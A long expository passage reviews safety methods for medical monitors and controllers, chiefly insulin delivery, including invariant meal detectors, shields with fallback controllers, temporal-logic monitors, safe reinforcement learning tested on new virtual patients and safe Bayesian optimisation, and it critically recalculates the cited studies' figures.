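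The detector compares two neighboring time windows and tests which is more likely to contain a meal. As time passes, a real meal moves from the more recent window into the older one, and so does the evidence for it. The detector adds up this evidence for each moment and raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for long enough.

Weimer and colleagues tested their detector on records from 61 people with type 1 diabetes, who wore a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) for 17 days on average. They compared it with three other detectors that rely on how fast glucose rises, and set all four to about two false alarms a day.

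| Detector | Reported meals detected | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-invariant | 86.9% | 2.01 |
| Harvey and colleagues | 79.4% | 1.97 |
| Dassau and colleagues | 74.1% | 1.99 |
| Lee and Bequette | 73.4% | 1.99 |

The invariant detector also had the best worst-case performance. Among the 53 patients with at least ten reported meals, it found at least 55 percent of each person's meals and gave no one more than 3.7 false alarms a day. The other three detectors had lower minimum detection rates and higher maximum false alarm rates.

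Still, 3.7 false alarms a day is nearly twice the average. If every patient had a true rate of two a day, the highest rate among 53 patients over 17 days would be about 2.8 by chance alone. Some of the excess may reflect short records, or unreported meals, since the study counts an alarm after an unreported meal as false. The individual analysis leaves out the eight people with fewer than ten reported meals, who could have had the highest apparent rates for the same reason.

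Other scoring rules favor the detectors. Any alarm within two hours of a reported meal counts as correct, although a large meal can take glucose past 180 mg/dL in half an hour. Weimer and colleagues also leave out false alarms within 30 minutes of a correction dose, on the grounds that the patient needed insulin anyway. They chose the window lengths that worked best on the data they tried, so results on new patients could be somewhat worse. This is hard to check because the main text and the appendix give different window lengths.

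An earlier version of the detector, introduced in *Towards a Model-Based Meal Detector for Type I Diabetics* (Chen, Weimer and colleagues, 2015), had performed far better in simulation. It found 99.6 percent of meals in 10,000 virtual patients, with one false alarm every 24 days, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Parameter-invariant Monitors for Medical CPS*. Two false alarms a day is almost 50 times as many. The two tests used different settings, but simulated patients also have perfect meal records and eat only at programmed times.

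### Lung shunts in infants

A pulmonary shunt occurs when blood flows through both lungs but only one is receiving air, for example because a breathing tube has slipped too far down. Surgeons operating on a lung sometimes request this. In infants, blood oxygen can then fall dangerously, and the usual fingertip sensor shows the fall late because the blood takes time to reach the finger.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Critical Pulmonary Shunts in Infants*, look for earlier signs in exhaled carbon dioxide, which the anesthesia machine records every 15 seconds. While both lungs work, their model is

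$$y_k=\frac{2a}{V_k}\,(y_{k-2}+m)+\text{noise}$$

Here $y_k$ is the current carbon dioxide reading and $y_{k-2}$ is the one from 30 seconds earlier, roughly the time an infant's blood takes to go around the body. $V_k$ depends on the measured breathing rate and volume. The unknown $m$ is the carbon dioxide that metabolism adds, and $a$ describes how the gas passes from the blood into the lungs. During a shunt, all the air goes to one lung, so the blood passing the other keeps its carbon dioxide and the equation changes. The test removes $a$ and $m$ by projection. It treats a missing reading as another unknown and removes it too.

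The data came from 484 operations at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia between 2005 and 2014. Of these, 167 involved a shunt, and Ivanov and colleagues could evaluate detection in 61 of them. They used the 317 operations without a shunt to measure false alarms.

Weimer and colleagues report that, at one false alarm an hour, the invariant monitor detected 88 percent of the critical shunts, while a standard change detector, cumulative sum (CUSUM), detected 18 percent. The invariant monitor's warning came on average about 90 seconds before oxygen saturation dropped, which Ivanov and colleagues' anesthesiologists considered enough time to find the problem and give more oxygen. CUSUM first has to estimate each infant's parameters, and it did badly because noisy and missing readings made those estimates poor and because the model captures general trends but predicts individual values poorly.

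A detection counted if it came up to five minutes before the drop or two minutes after it, so some of the 88 percent came after the drop. An alarm that sounded at random once an hour would fall in this seven-minute window about 11 percent of the time. CUSUM was therefore not much better than chance, but the invariant monitor was clearly better. The larger limitation is that Ivanov and colleagues excluded 106 shunt operations because the drop came in the first 15 minutes or too many readings were missing. If all of these counted as missed, the monitor would have detected about 53 of 167 shunts, or 32 percent. This figure is pessimistic because some shunts do not cause a critical drop in oxygen.

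Ivanov and colleagues set the threshold for a false alarm rate of 1 percent per test and observed about 0.5 percent. At 240 tests an hour, that is still about one false alarm an hour. They measured an average of 0.95 an hour after merging consecutive alarms and counting alarms near any drop in oxygen saturation as true.

### When the false alarm rate varies after all

The false alarm rate is constant only if the noise has the same statistical form in every patient. If that form is not Gaussian, the rate is still constant but can differ from the one the designer chose. For example, if one reading in ten has ten times the usual noise, the three-reading test gives false alarms 6.3 percent of the time instead of 5, at every level and noise scale. A patient whose sensor produces such spikes therefore gets more false alarms than one whose sensor does not.

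The shunt monitor shows this sensitivity to equipment. It gave 1.21 false alarms an hour in the older recordings and 0.64 in the newer ones, a drop that Ivanov and colleagues attribute to better sensors. An earlier version had given 2.15 an hour on the older recordings. They reduced that rate with rules that came from inspecting the data rather than from the theory of invariance, such as doubling the alarm threshold when a breathing-rate reading looked wrong.

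The model's structure also has to be right. The projection removes the effect of insulin sensitivity, whatever its value, as long as it stays constant within the window. If exercise changes sensitivity halfway through, or stress raises glucose without food, the remainder contains a signal that comes from neither food nor random noise. The warnings in the decision table may catch this, but if the signal resembles a meal, the detector will report a meal.

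A less obvious problem is that the theory treats $F$ as known, while in the meal detector $F$ contains past glucose readings, which have errors of their own. Suppose true glucose, measured from its resting level, follows $g_k=a\,g_{k-1}$ and the sensor shows $r_k=g_k+e_k$. Then

$$r_k=a\,r_{k-1}+(e_k-a\,e_{k-1})$$

The term in brackets acts as noise, but it contains the patient's parameter $a$. If the sensor errors are independent, neighboring noise terms have a correlation of $-a/(1+a^2)$, which is −0.40 for a patient with $a=0.5$ and −0.50 for one with $a=0.9$. Because this correlation varies between patients, the proof of a constant false alarm rate no longer applies. The shunt monitor has the same weakness, because its matrix contains past carbon dioxide readings.

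Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that the noise assumptions may not hold in practice, and they describe the observed false alarm rates as near-constant. For both medical monitors, the constant rate is therefore a design goal with good empirical support, but a hospital would still have to measure it on its own patients and equipment.

### Comparison with learned detectors

A neural network can learn to detect events without anyone choosing signal shapes, but ordinary training does not keep its false alarm rate constant. *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (Diskin, Okun and Wiesel, 2022) compared a network with a classical invariant test on simulated data. Both had to find a constant signal of unknown strength in noise of unknown scale. With Gaussian noise, the two were about equally accurate, but the network's false alarm rate changed considerably with the noise scale.

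Diskin and colleagues then added a penalty during training. The penalty grows with the difference between the network's output distributions at different noise scales when no signal is present. The resulting network had a nearly constant false alarm rate and lost little accuracy. When the noise contained large spikes, both networks detected the signal better than the classical test, which assumes Gaussian noise. But the penalty needs many simulated examples at each noise scale, and training covers only the scales the designer simulates. Training a medical monitor this way would require a good simulator of the patient.

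Published studies do not yet show how learned meal detectors compare with invariant ones. *An ensemble machine learning approach for the detection of unannounced meals* combines three learning methods, but trains and tests them on virtual patients. Cheema (2023), in *Data Driven Classifiers for Early Meal Detection Using ECG*, uses heart signals instead of glucose. Both networks in that study found every meal in the test phase, but the subjects were healthy. Diabetes can damage the nerves that control the heart, so the result may not hold for patients with diabetes. A fair comparison would run the invariant and learned detectors on the same clinical records and report each patient's false alarm rate.

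The invariant approach has also been tested on a small scale for detecting internal bleeding, using the pulse signal from a finger or ear sensor. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania report few false alarms in intensive care patients, but a detection could come anywhere within a twelve-hour window around the nurse's note. Other monitors compare a patient's readings with those of many candidate patients instead of removing the unknown parameters.

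### A false meal alarm that delivers insulin

Two false alarms a day may be acceptable if an alarm only reminds the user to take a missed dose, because users know whether they have eaten. *Meal detection based on non-individualized moving horizon estimation and classification* distinguishes this use from fully automated systems, in which a detected meal could temporarily change the controller's settings. If someone eats three meals a day and the detector finds 86.9 percent of them, two false alarms a day would make up about 43 percent of all alarms, and an automated system would respond to those too.

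Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate or lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the system gives 3 units at each alarm, enough for a 30-gram snack. If the alarm is false and glucose is 130 mg/dL, 3 units are enough to lower it by 150 mg/dL, which exceeds the patient's entire glucose level. The pump can pause its background delivery, but at 1 unit an hour it needs three hours to withhold 3 units. The largest dose that would not by itself take this patient below 70 mg/dL is 1.2 units, which covers only 12 grams of carbohydrate when the meal is real.

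If false alarms occur independently at a rate of two a day, about one in five is followed by another within three hours, while the dose given for the first is still acting. Even when the false alarm rate is the same for every patient, the risk is not, because the same mistaken dose does more harm to a patient who is more sensitive to insulin.

The detector's formulas measure the size of an unexplained change in glucose but ignore its direction, so a sudden drop counts as much toward detecting a meal as an equally sudden rise. If a sleeping user lies on the sensor and causes a falsely low reading (a compression low), the detector could report a meal. To dose safely, an automatic system would at least have to check that glucose is rising.

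Weimer and colleagues warn that insulin given after a false detection could be fatal, and suggest using the detector to back up meal information from the user and to alert a controller. Campos-Náñez and Kovatchev (2016), in *Impact of Meal Constituents on Artificial Pancreas Algorithms*, point out that the comparison of the four detectors used archival data. None of the false alarms led to an insulin dose, so the comparison measured how often the detector is wrong but not how much harm its errors would cause.

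## Shields and fallback controllers

Briefly pausing insulin because of a false alarm usually does far less harm than delivering insulin because of one. Designers can therefore make a learned policy safer by putting a shield, a check that can block or change a doubtful dose, between the policy and the patient.

The learned policy proposes a treatment, and the check compares the proposal with a safety rule or a forecast for this patient. If the proposal fails, a fallback controller takes over, for example by stopping insulin. The policy can be a large, unverified neural network because the developer only has to justify the check and the fallback, which can be much simpler.

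This gives a real guarantee only if the switch comes while the fallback can still succeed. Call a patient's state recoverable if the fallback, starting from that state, keeps the patient safe from then on. The check must approve a treatment only if the patient is certain to stay safe until the next check and to be in a recoverable state when it comes. The proof is an induction, like the one for vancomycin:

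1. The patient starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the check approves the policy's proposal, the patient is safe and still recoverable at the next check.
3. If the check rejects the proposal, the fallback acts. It keeps the patient safe, and the patient remains recoverable.
4. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the patient stays safe whatever the policy proposes.

The proof needs no information about the policy. It does need to know which states are recoverable, and that depends on the patient's physiology.

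### Stopping insulin in time

The obvious fallback for an insulin pump is to stop, but the timing matters because insulin already under the skin keeps acting. Patient B's insulin action is 0.02 per minute when a meal ends. We assume that it stays at that level for 30 minutes after the pump stops, then halves every 28 minutes. The last column of the table assumes that exercise has made insulin 50 percent more effective.

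| Glucose when the pump stops (mg/dL) | Lowest glucose, usual sensitivity | Lowest glucose after exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 77 | 64 |
| 130 | 75 | 62 |
| 90 | 69 | 58 |

At B's usual insulin sensitivity, stopping the pump at 100 mg/dL keeps glucose from falling below 71. But a sensor with a 15-minute lag still shows 100 when B's true glucose is 82, and stopping the pump then leads to a low of 68. After exercise, even stopping at 150 is too late. A rule based on glucose alone cannot identify the recoverable states, because it ignores insulin that has yet to act.

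Stopping is also safe only for a limited time. People with type 1 diabetes who get no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A pump therefore needs a rule for restarting, which requires some estimate of the patient's state.

### Safety rules in temporal logic

An early attempt to include insulin on board in the check came from Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*. Their monitor watches the insulin controller for unsafe commands, whether these come from a software fault or an attack. It uses twelve rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. Two of the rules are

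$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(BG<\beta_{21}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{stop insulin}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(BG<BG_T\ \wedge\ BG'<0\ \wedge\ IOB'<0\ \wedge\ IOB>\beta_7\;\Rightarrow\;\text{do not increase insulin}\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $BG$ is blood glucose, $BG_T$ is its target, and $IOB$ is insulin on board. A prime marks a rate of change. The second rule forbids an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling and plenty of insulin is still active. Experts choose the form of each rule, and an optimization program fits the thresholds $\beta$ to simulated runs in which a fault led to danger.

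Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on 20 virtual patients over 12 hours without food, as if the patients had gone to sleep after dinner. The researchers introduced 882 faults per patient, for example by freezing a variable or setting the insulin rate to its maximum. With one of the two simulators, 34 percent of the runs became hazardous, with a range of 7 to 92 percent across patients. The hazard came about three hours after the fault on average. Faults that caused too much insulin were particularly harmful because the insulin kept lowering glucose after the fault ended.

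The monitor warned about two hours ahead on average and missed no more than about 2 percent of hazards. When it detected an unsafe command, it stopped insulin if glucose was likely to go too low, or gave a fixed maximum dose if glucose was likely to go too high. Zhou and colleagues paired the same response with three other monitors:

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards after false alarms |
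|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Forecast of the next glucose value | 4.3% | 123 |

The forecasting monitor usually warned more than an hour and a half later than the temporal-logic rules, when little could be done. The decision tree warned earliest, but it intervened so often when nothing was wrong that it caused many hazards itself. Even the best monitor failed to prevent 46 percent of hazards, although it had predicted nearly all of them. Better detection would not have helped much, because the weakness was in the response. Zhou and colleagues point out that a system with only an insulin pump has limited means of recovery.

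The thresholds also depended heavily on the patient. In three patients, thresholds fitted to other people missed 21 to 28 percent of hazards, while the patients' own thresholds missed 0 to 2 percent. Researchers can fit a patient's own thresholds to faults in a simulator, but they cannot deliberately give a new user dangerous doses to do the same. The tests also assumed correct sensor readings.

*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) makes the language better suited to clinical goals by adding an operator that counts the total time a condition has held. It can express the requirement that glucose be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4 percent of a day, above 180 for less than 25 percent, and in range for at least 70 percent. The monitor can sometimes give a result before the day is over. With 288 readings a day, the twelfth reading below 70 breaks the first limit. If only a few readings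 have been low by late evening, too little time is left to break it.

Such a rule is useful for deciding whether a device should stay in use, but it cannot be the only trigger for a fallback, because a day with 55 minutes at 40 mg/dL would satisfy it.

### Eight algorithms tested on new patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) examines whether policies that are safe for one patient remain safe for others. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the average total safety penalty, which here is based mainly on dangerous glucose levels. The average covers only the patients in the training simulation, so the limit provides no guarantee for other patients.

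The study simulated children, adolescents and adults, each in three versions: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. The policies recommend insulin boluses and snacks every five minutes, while the basal rate stays fixed. Being able to recommend snacks makes the task easier than running an insulin pump alone, because the policy can raise glucose with food. The policy also receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal.

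Kwon and colleagues used each of eight algorithms to train a separate policy for each of the nine combinations of age group and diabetes type. They trained each policy on one virtual patient for 5 million steps, or nearly 48 years of simulated treatment, then tested it for seven simulated days on the other nine patients in the group.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patients in range 83 to 89 percent of the time, but kept new patients in range only 74 to 78 percent of the time. The average risk index also rose, from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. This index is close to zero at 112 mg/dL and rises toward both extremes, reaching about 7.7 at 70 and 180 mg/dL. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had failed in training, where it kept patients in range only 37 percent of the time.

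Some of this gap may exist because the training patient was easier to treat than the average of the nine others, and the study does not report how well a policy trained on those nine would have done. Still, a developer who had tested only on the training patient would have expected much better results than the new patients got.

### A shield with a personalized forecast

The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested forecasts each patient's glucose for the next two hours. Its predictor contains several small neural networks, each producing its own curve of glucose changes. A new patient's forecast is a weighted sum of these curves. The weights come from a short calculation on the patient's recent data, without retraining any network:

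$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\lVert Gw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$G$ contains the curves the networks would have predicted for recent periods, and $y$ contains the changes that followed. The first term makes the weighted sum fit these changes. The second term keeps the weights small, so a short or noisy record does not produce extreme values.

At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favors a snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate and penalizes every bolus.
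2. If glucose is between 70 and 180, it penalizes all but the two lowest bolus settings.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, it takes the boluses that the policy considers most likely, combines each with every snack size and forecasts the result. It penalizes a combination if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180.
4. If it finds no danger, it leaves the policy's choice unchanged.

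The forecasts require some of the patient's past data. Until enough is available, the shield uses only its fixed rules, so a new user has no personalized protection at first.

The table shows how much time in range the policies lost on new patients, averaged over the three diabetes types, and how much the shield then added for each type. All figures are percentage points.

| Algorithm | Change on new patients, no shield | Shield's effect, type 1 | Shield's effect, type 2 with pump | Shield's effect, type 2 without pump |
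|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −10.6 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | −10.1 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | −8.9 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| CRPO | −10.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| TRPO-Lag | −8.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| FOCOPS | −12.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CUP | −11.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the shield raised time in range by 13 to 14 points for two strong algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, to 95 and 93 percent. Kwon and colleagues emphasize these gains, but the largest gain in type 1 diabetes, where mistakes are most dangerous, was 8 points. Each result averages three training runs, and some results varied widely between runs. For example, RCPO's shielded time in range in type 2 diabetes with a pump had a standard deviation of more than 10 points.

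The shield intervened in 17 to 34 percent of decisions. At that rate it is practically a second controller, and a developer would have to test it as thoroughly as the first. The shield also made the simulations roughly 30 to 40 times slower, though this may be acceptable for a device that updates its output every five minutes.

### Fixed rules that cause high glucose

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that does not use forecasts, modeled on the low-glucose suspend function of commercial pumps. It blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. Below 70, it forces a snack and blocks any bolus. Above 250, it forces a correction dose if less than 2 units of bolus insulin are still active.

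This shield lowered time in range in 18 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, and raised the risk index in 23. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, the reported rate of lows fell from 13.3 to 3.5 percent, but the rate of highs rose from 2.0 to 14.2 percent and time in range fell from 79 to 73 percent. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction dose causes a low, the low triggers a snack, and the snack raises glucose again.

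They report that fixed rules can do better than forecasts when the underlying policy is poor, as with PCPO and CUP. The predictive shield only changes the probabilities of the policy's own proposals, so it can help little if good proposals are rare. In their detailed results, however, fixed rules gave a higher time in range in only one case, PCPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump (47 percent, compared with 45 percent for the predictive shield).

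The fixed rules, however, produced fewer glucose lows than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations. With CPO in type 1 diabetes, the rate was 1.8 percent under fixed rules and 5.5 percent under the predictive shield. A developer who wants the best average control would choose the predictive shield, but one whose safety property is "no hypoglycemia" might prefer the fixed rules and accept more high glucose. The ideal design would keep the rule that blocks insulin and replace the ones that force a correction dose or a snack, but the study did not test the rules separately.

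### What the predictive shield guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, their shield keeps true glucose at or above 70 for the next two hours with probability at least $1-\alpha$. First, for any action, there must be at least a $1-\alpha$ probability that the forecast never exceeds true glucose by more than $\varepsilon$ during those two hours. Second, the shield must permit only actions whose lowest forecast is at least $70+\varepsilon$. The result follows because true glucose is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the forecast when the forecast is that accurate.

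The shield in the experiments does not meet the theorem's conditions, partly because it never forbids an action. It multiplies the probability of a flagged action by $e^{-5}$, $e^{-10}$ or $e^{-15}$, depending on the algorithm, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Kwon and colleagues chose finite penalties to discourage risky actions while leaving some probability for the alternatives. But suppose the policy gives an unsafe bolus a 99 percent probability and a safe action 1 percent. With the weakest penalty, the probability of the unsafe bolus is still

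$$\frac{0.99\,e^{-5}}{0.99\,e^{-5}+0.01}\approx 0.40$$

With the next penalty it is 0.4 percent. If the shield flags every available action, they all get the same penalty and their probabilities do not change. A shield meant to guarantee safety needs a default action for this case, such as giving no bolus.

The forecasts also cover only the boluses that the policy is most likely to choose. Penalizing these makes the other boluses more probable, even though the shield has not checked them. The limit on bolus size when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL reduces this problem, but it is also a finite penalty.

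Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the shield switches its forecasts off and relies on the policy. Kwon and colleagues explain that small amounts of noise in this range made the shield overreact, for instance by repeatedly recommending rescue snacks. This happened partly because the test's forecast period includes the present, so every action fails once glucose is below 80. Switching the test off avoids pointless corrections, but it leaves decisions near the hypoglycemia limit to a policy that proved unreliable on new patients in the same study. The simulator provides some protection by rejecting every bolus when glucose is below 70, and a real device would need the same rule. A better test for this range would compare the available actions and choose the one with the safest predicted recovery.

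The safety margin is also too small for many patients. Kwon and colleagues set the threshold at 80 mg/dL because 10 is about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 in its main test. But they also report errors for unseen patients, and these are much larger. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL and an average of zero. A forecast of 80 then hides a true value below 70 with probability

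$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{70-80}{15}\right)\approx 0.25$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reduce this to 5 percent, the threshold would have to be $70+1.645\times 15\approx 95$ mg/dL. The next table repeats the calculation with the study's own errors, again assuming a normal distribution.

| Patients | Average size of error (mg/dL) | Chance that a forecast of 80 hides a value below 70 | Threshold for a 5% chance |
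|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's main test | 2.8 | 1% | 77 |
| Unseen adults, type 2 with pump | 8.1 | 16% | 87 |
| Unseen adults, type 1 | 12.8 | 27% | 96 |
| Unseen children, type 1 | 30.0 | 40% | 132 |

These figures apply to one moment, but the theorem requires the forecast to be accurate throughout the two hours, which would need an even wider margin. Adapting the predictor to each patient hardly changes the result, since it reduced the average error for children with type 1 diabetes from 31.1 to 30.0. A threshold of 132 would also reject most ordinary doses, because many systems aim for glucose below that level.

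The shield's simulation results are encouraging, but they do not guarantee safety for a new patient. A developer could get closer to a guarantee by forbidding flagged actions outright, adding a default action and setting the margin by conformal prediction on whole patients. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could still invalidate the forecasts.

### Use outside the design conditions

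A device should also switch to its fallback when its user or surroundings no longer match the conditions it was designed for. It is easy to check whether inputs are within the ranges in the vancomycin proof, or whether a pump's sensor is still transmitting, but harder to recognize an unannounced meal.

Ngabonziza and colleagues propose a general method for such cases. The developer models normal operation and has the device raise an alert when measurements depart from the model by more than a set threshold. In their test on unannounced snacks, an image classifier trained separately for each of five patients was correct 60 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, since half of the images showed a snack.

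An accuracy of 65 percent is too low to control a fallback. If one period in ten contains an unannounced snack, and the classifier is right 65 percent of the time both with and without a snack, only 17 percent of its alarms would be correct. Each snack recording also runs until two hours after the snack, so a device that needed the full recording would recognize the snack at least two hours late. Detectors designed to have the same false alarm rate in every patient may do better, but they can still miss changes that do not resemble the event they were built to detect.

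The right fallback depends on which assumption has failed. If the sensor is faulty, a rule that suspends insulin at low glucose is unreliable because it uses the same sensor. The pump could return to the user's preset basal rate, which needs no glucose readings, but that rate may be too high after hard exercise. No single fallback is safe in every situation, so a developer has to justify one for each type of failure, including failures that the device cannot tell apart.

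### Handing control to someone asleep or busy

Many systems use a person as their last fallback. Ngabonziza and colleagues argue that human oversight remains essential in ambiguous situations, for example when a patient has to act urgently to save their own life. The safety argument then depends partly on the person, and a guarantee still holds only if the patient is recoverable when the person acts.

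Suppose patient B is asleep and needs 20 minutes to wake up and find sugar, which takes another 15 minutes to work. If insulin action stays constant, B's glucose falls below 70 mg/dL 56 minutes after the meal ends, so the alarm has to sound by minute 21. At that point B's true glucose is about 96 mg/dL, but a sensor with a 15-minute lag shows about 128, which is a normal reading. An alarm that sounded at every falling reading of 128 would wake B unnecessarily on many nights.

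More alarms can therefore make the handover less safe. If a check catches 90 percent of dangerous lows and the user responds in time to 80 percent of the alarms, the user responds in time to 72 percent of dangerous lows. A more sensitive check might catch 98 percent but sound so often that the user responds in time to only 60 percent of alarms, which would reduce the combined figure to about 59 percent. A developer needs to measure the response rate, day and night, in people who have used the device for months, because volunteers in a short trial are probably more attentive.

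Kwon and colleagues tested what happens when patients follow only some of the recommendations. With 50 percent acceptance, the predictive shield still added 2 to 5 percentage points to time in range. But a sleeping person may miss every recommendation for eight hours in a row, including the rescue snack that the shield relies on below 60 mg/dL. A person who is driving or in a meeting may hear the alarm and still postpone eating.

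The pump should therefore do everything it safely can on its own before alerting anyone. If it predicts low glucose, it can stop insulin first and sound the alarm only if the forecast stays low. If nobody responds, it can then alert a second person, such as a parent. In an operating room, the handover can be much faster if an anesthesiologist is present, but hospitals that automate anesthesia to save staff time would lose some of that protection.

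Whoever takes over also needs to know what the device has already done. Suppose a user sees a reading of 220 mg/dL and takes 2 units to correct it, not knowing that the pump has just delivered 2 units for the same reason. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the four units together could lower it to 20 mg/dL. An alarm that hands control to the user should show the insulin on board next to the glucose reading.

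## Learning a new patient without harming them

A shield needs a forecast of how this patient will respond to a dose, but on the first day the device has to treat the patient without any data from them. Each early dose is therefore also an experiment. A larger dose reveals more about the patient's insulin sensitivity but does more harm if the device's estimate of that sensitivity is wrong.

### Starting from the average patient

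Devices usually start from a population prior, a probability distribution for the new patient's parameters estimated from earlier patients' data. As readings arrive, the device moves its estimate from the population average toward values that fit the patient's own data.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowered earlier patients' glucose by 50 mg/dL on average, with a standard deviation of 15 between patients. Each night, long after the last meal, the device gives the new user an extra half unit and measures the fall. Other influences change the fall by about 15 mg/dL, so each night's estimate of the effect per unit has a standard deviation of 30. The model is hierarchical because it has two levels: nights vary around the patient's true sensitivity, and patients vary around the population average. If both follow a bell curve and $n$ nights give an average of $\bar y$, the estimate is

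$$\hat\theta=\frac{50/15^2+n\bar y/30^2}{1/15^2+n/30^2}=\frac{4\times 50+n\bar y}{4+n}$$

The population average counts as much as four nights of the patient's own data. The standard deviation of the estimate is $30/\sqrt{n+4}$.

The table shows a fairly typical patient, whose true sensitivity is 60 mg/dL per unit, and an unusual one, whose true sensitivity is 100. It assumes each patient's measurements average to the true value. In the last column, the device uses its current estimate to choose a dose meant to lower the unusual patient's glucose from 180 to 120 mg/dL.

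| Nights of data | Estimate, typical patient | Estimate, unusual patient | 95% interval, unusual patient | Glucose the unusual patient reaches (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 21 to 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 52 | 60 | 34 to 86 | 80 |
| 4 | 55 | 75 | 54 to 96 | 100 |
| 12 | 58 | 88 | 73 to 102 | 111 |
| 36 | 59 | 95 | 86 to 104 | 117 |

The prior works well for the typical patient. The unusually sensitive patient becomes hypoglycemic if the device gives the correction on the first day, and the 95 percent interval does not include that patient's true sensitivity until the eighth night. Under the bell curve, only about 1 patient in 2,300 is this sensitive, so the model treats the first few surprising nights mostly as noise.

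A cautious device would choose the dose from the sensitive end of the interval. On the first day this is 79 mg/dL per unit, which gives a dose of 0.76 units instead of 1.2. The unusual patient then reaches 104 mg/dL, while an average patient only comes down to 142 and waits longer for good control. Even this dose would lower glucose to 67 mg/dL in a patient with three times the average sensitivity, like the one Singh and colleagues simulated. A prior with heavier tails, which gives extreme patients more probability, would widen the first interval and let conflicting data change the estimate sooner.

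The spread between patients is also an estimate. If the developer had measured only 15 earlier patients, even without error, an estimated standard deviation of 15 would be compatible with a true value from 11 to 24. After four nights, the estimate for the unusual patient would be 67 if the spread were 11 and 86 if it were 24. A full hierarchical analysis averages over this uncertainty instead of fixing the spread at 15.

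Real priors have the same problem. Before the trial in *Two Years with a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, children needed an average of 0.85 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight per day, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A child one standard deviation below the average needs 0.61, so a device that started this child at the average would deliver 39 percent too much. The average rose to 0.92 in the first phase of the trial and to 1.04 in the extension, so a prior based on the children's earlier treatment would have become too low.

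### Safe Bayesian optimization

A device can also search for a patient's best setting without a model of the body. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. The safe version tries only settings that the model predicts are safe even under pessimistic assumptions.

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process. For each setting $x$ it gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ of the safety measure and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which grows with distance from the tested settings. The pessimistic estimate is

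$$\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the safety measure is the lowest glucose of the night, the limit is 70 mg/dL and $\beta$ is 2. A dose with an estimate of 95 and a standard deviation of 8 has a pessimistic value of 79 and passes. A dose with an estimate of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a pessimistic value of 60 and fails.

SafeOpt, the original algorithm from 2015, also uses a limit $L$ on how steeply the safety measure can change between settings. With safety limit $h$, it works as follows:

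1. Start with at least one setting that clinicians already know to be safe.
2. Calculate $\ell(x)$ for every setting.
3. Add a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some setting $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$.
4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those whose test might enlarge the set. Try the most uncertain of them.
5. Measure the result, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

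The search can miss the best treatment because the algorithm will never cross an unsafe range of doses, even if a better dose lies on the other side.

It can also fail dangerously if $L$ is too small. Suppose a pump adjusts the evening dose in steps of 0.2 units, and the pessimistic estimate of tonight's lowest glucose at the current dose is 90 mg/dL, which is 20 above the limit. The developer assumes that each step lowers glucose by at most 10, which matches the average sensitivity of 50 per unit, so the algorithm permits an increase of two steps. But this patient's glucose falls by 25 per step. Two steps lower it by 50, to 40 mg/dL, which is 30 below the limit. The algorithm can update the Gaussian process with this result only after the patient has had a severe overdose.

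With the correct slope of 25, the same margin would allow only 0.8 of a step, so a pump that adjusts in whole steps could not increase the dose.

### Trials in spinal cord and brain stimulation

This method suits electrical nerve stimulation better than insulin dosing, because the response comes quickly and a therapist can switch off the current. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) applied a variant called StageOpt to spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. StageOpt first enlarges the safe set and only then looks for the best setting, so in the first stage the therapist can simply ask whether the stimulation is comfortable. The paper reports that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation strategy.

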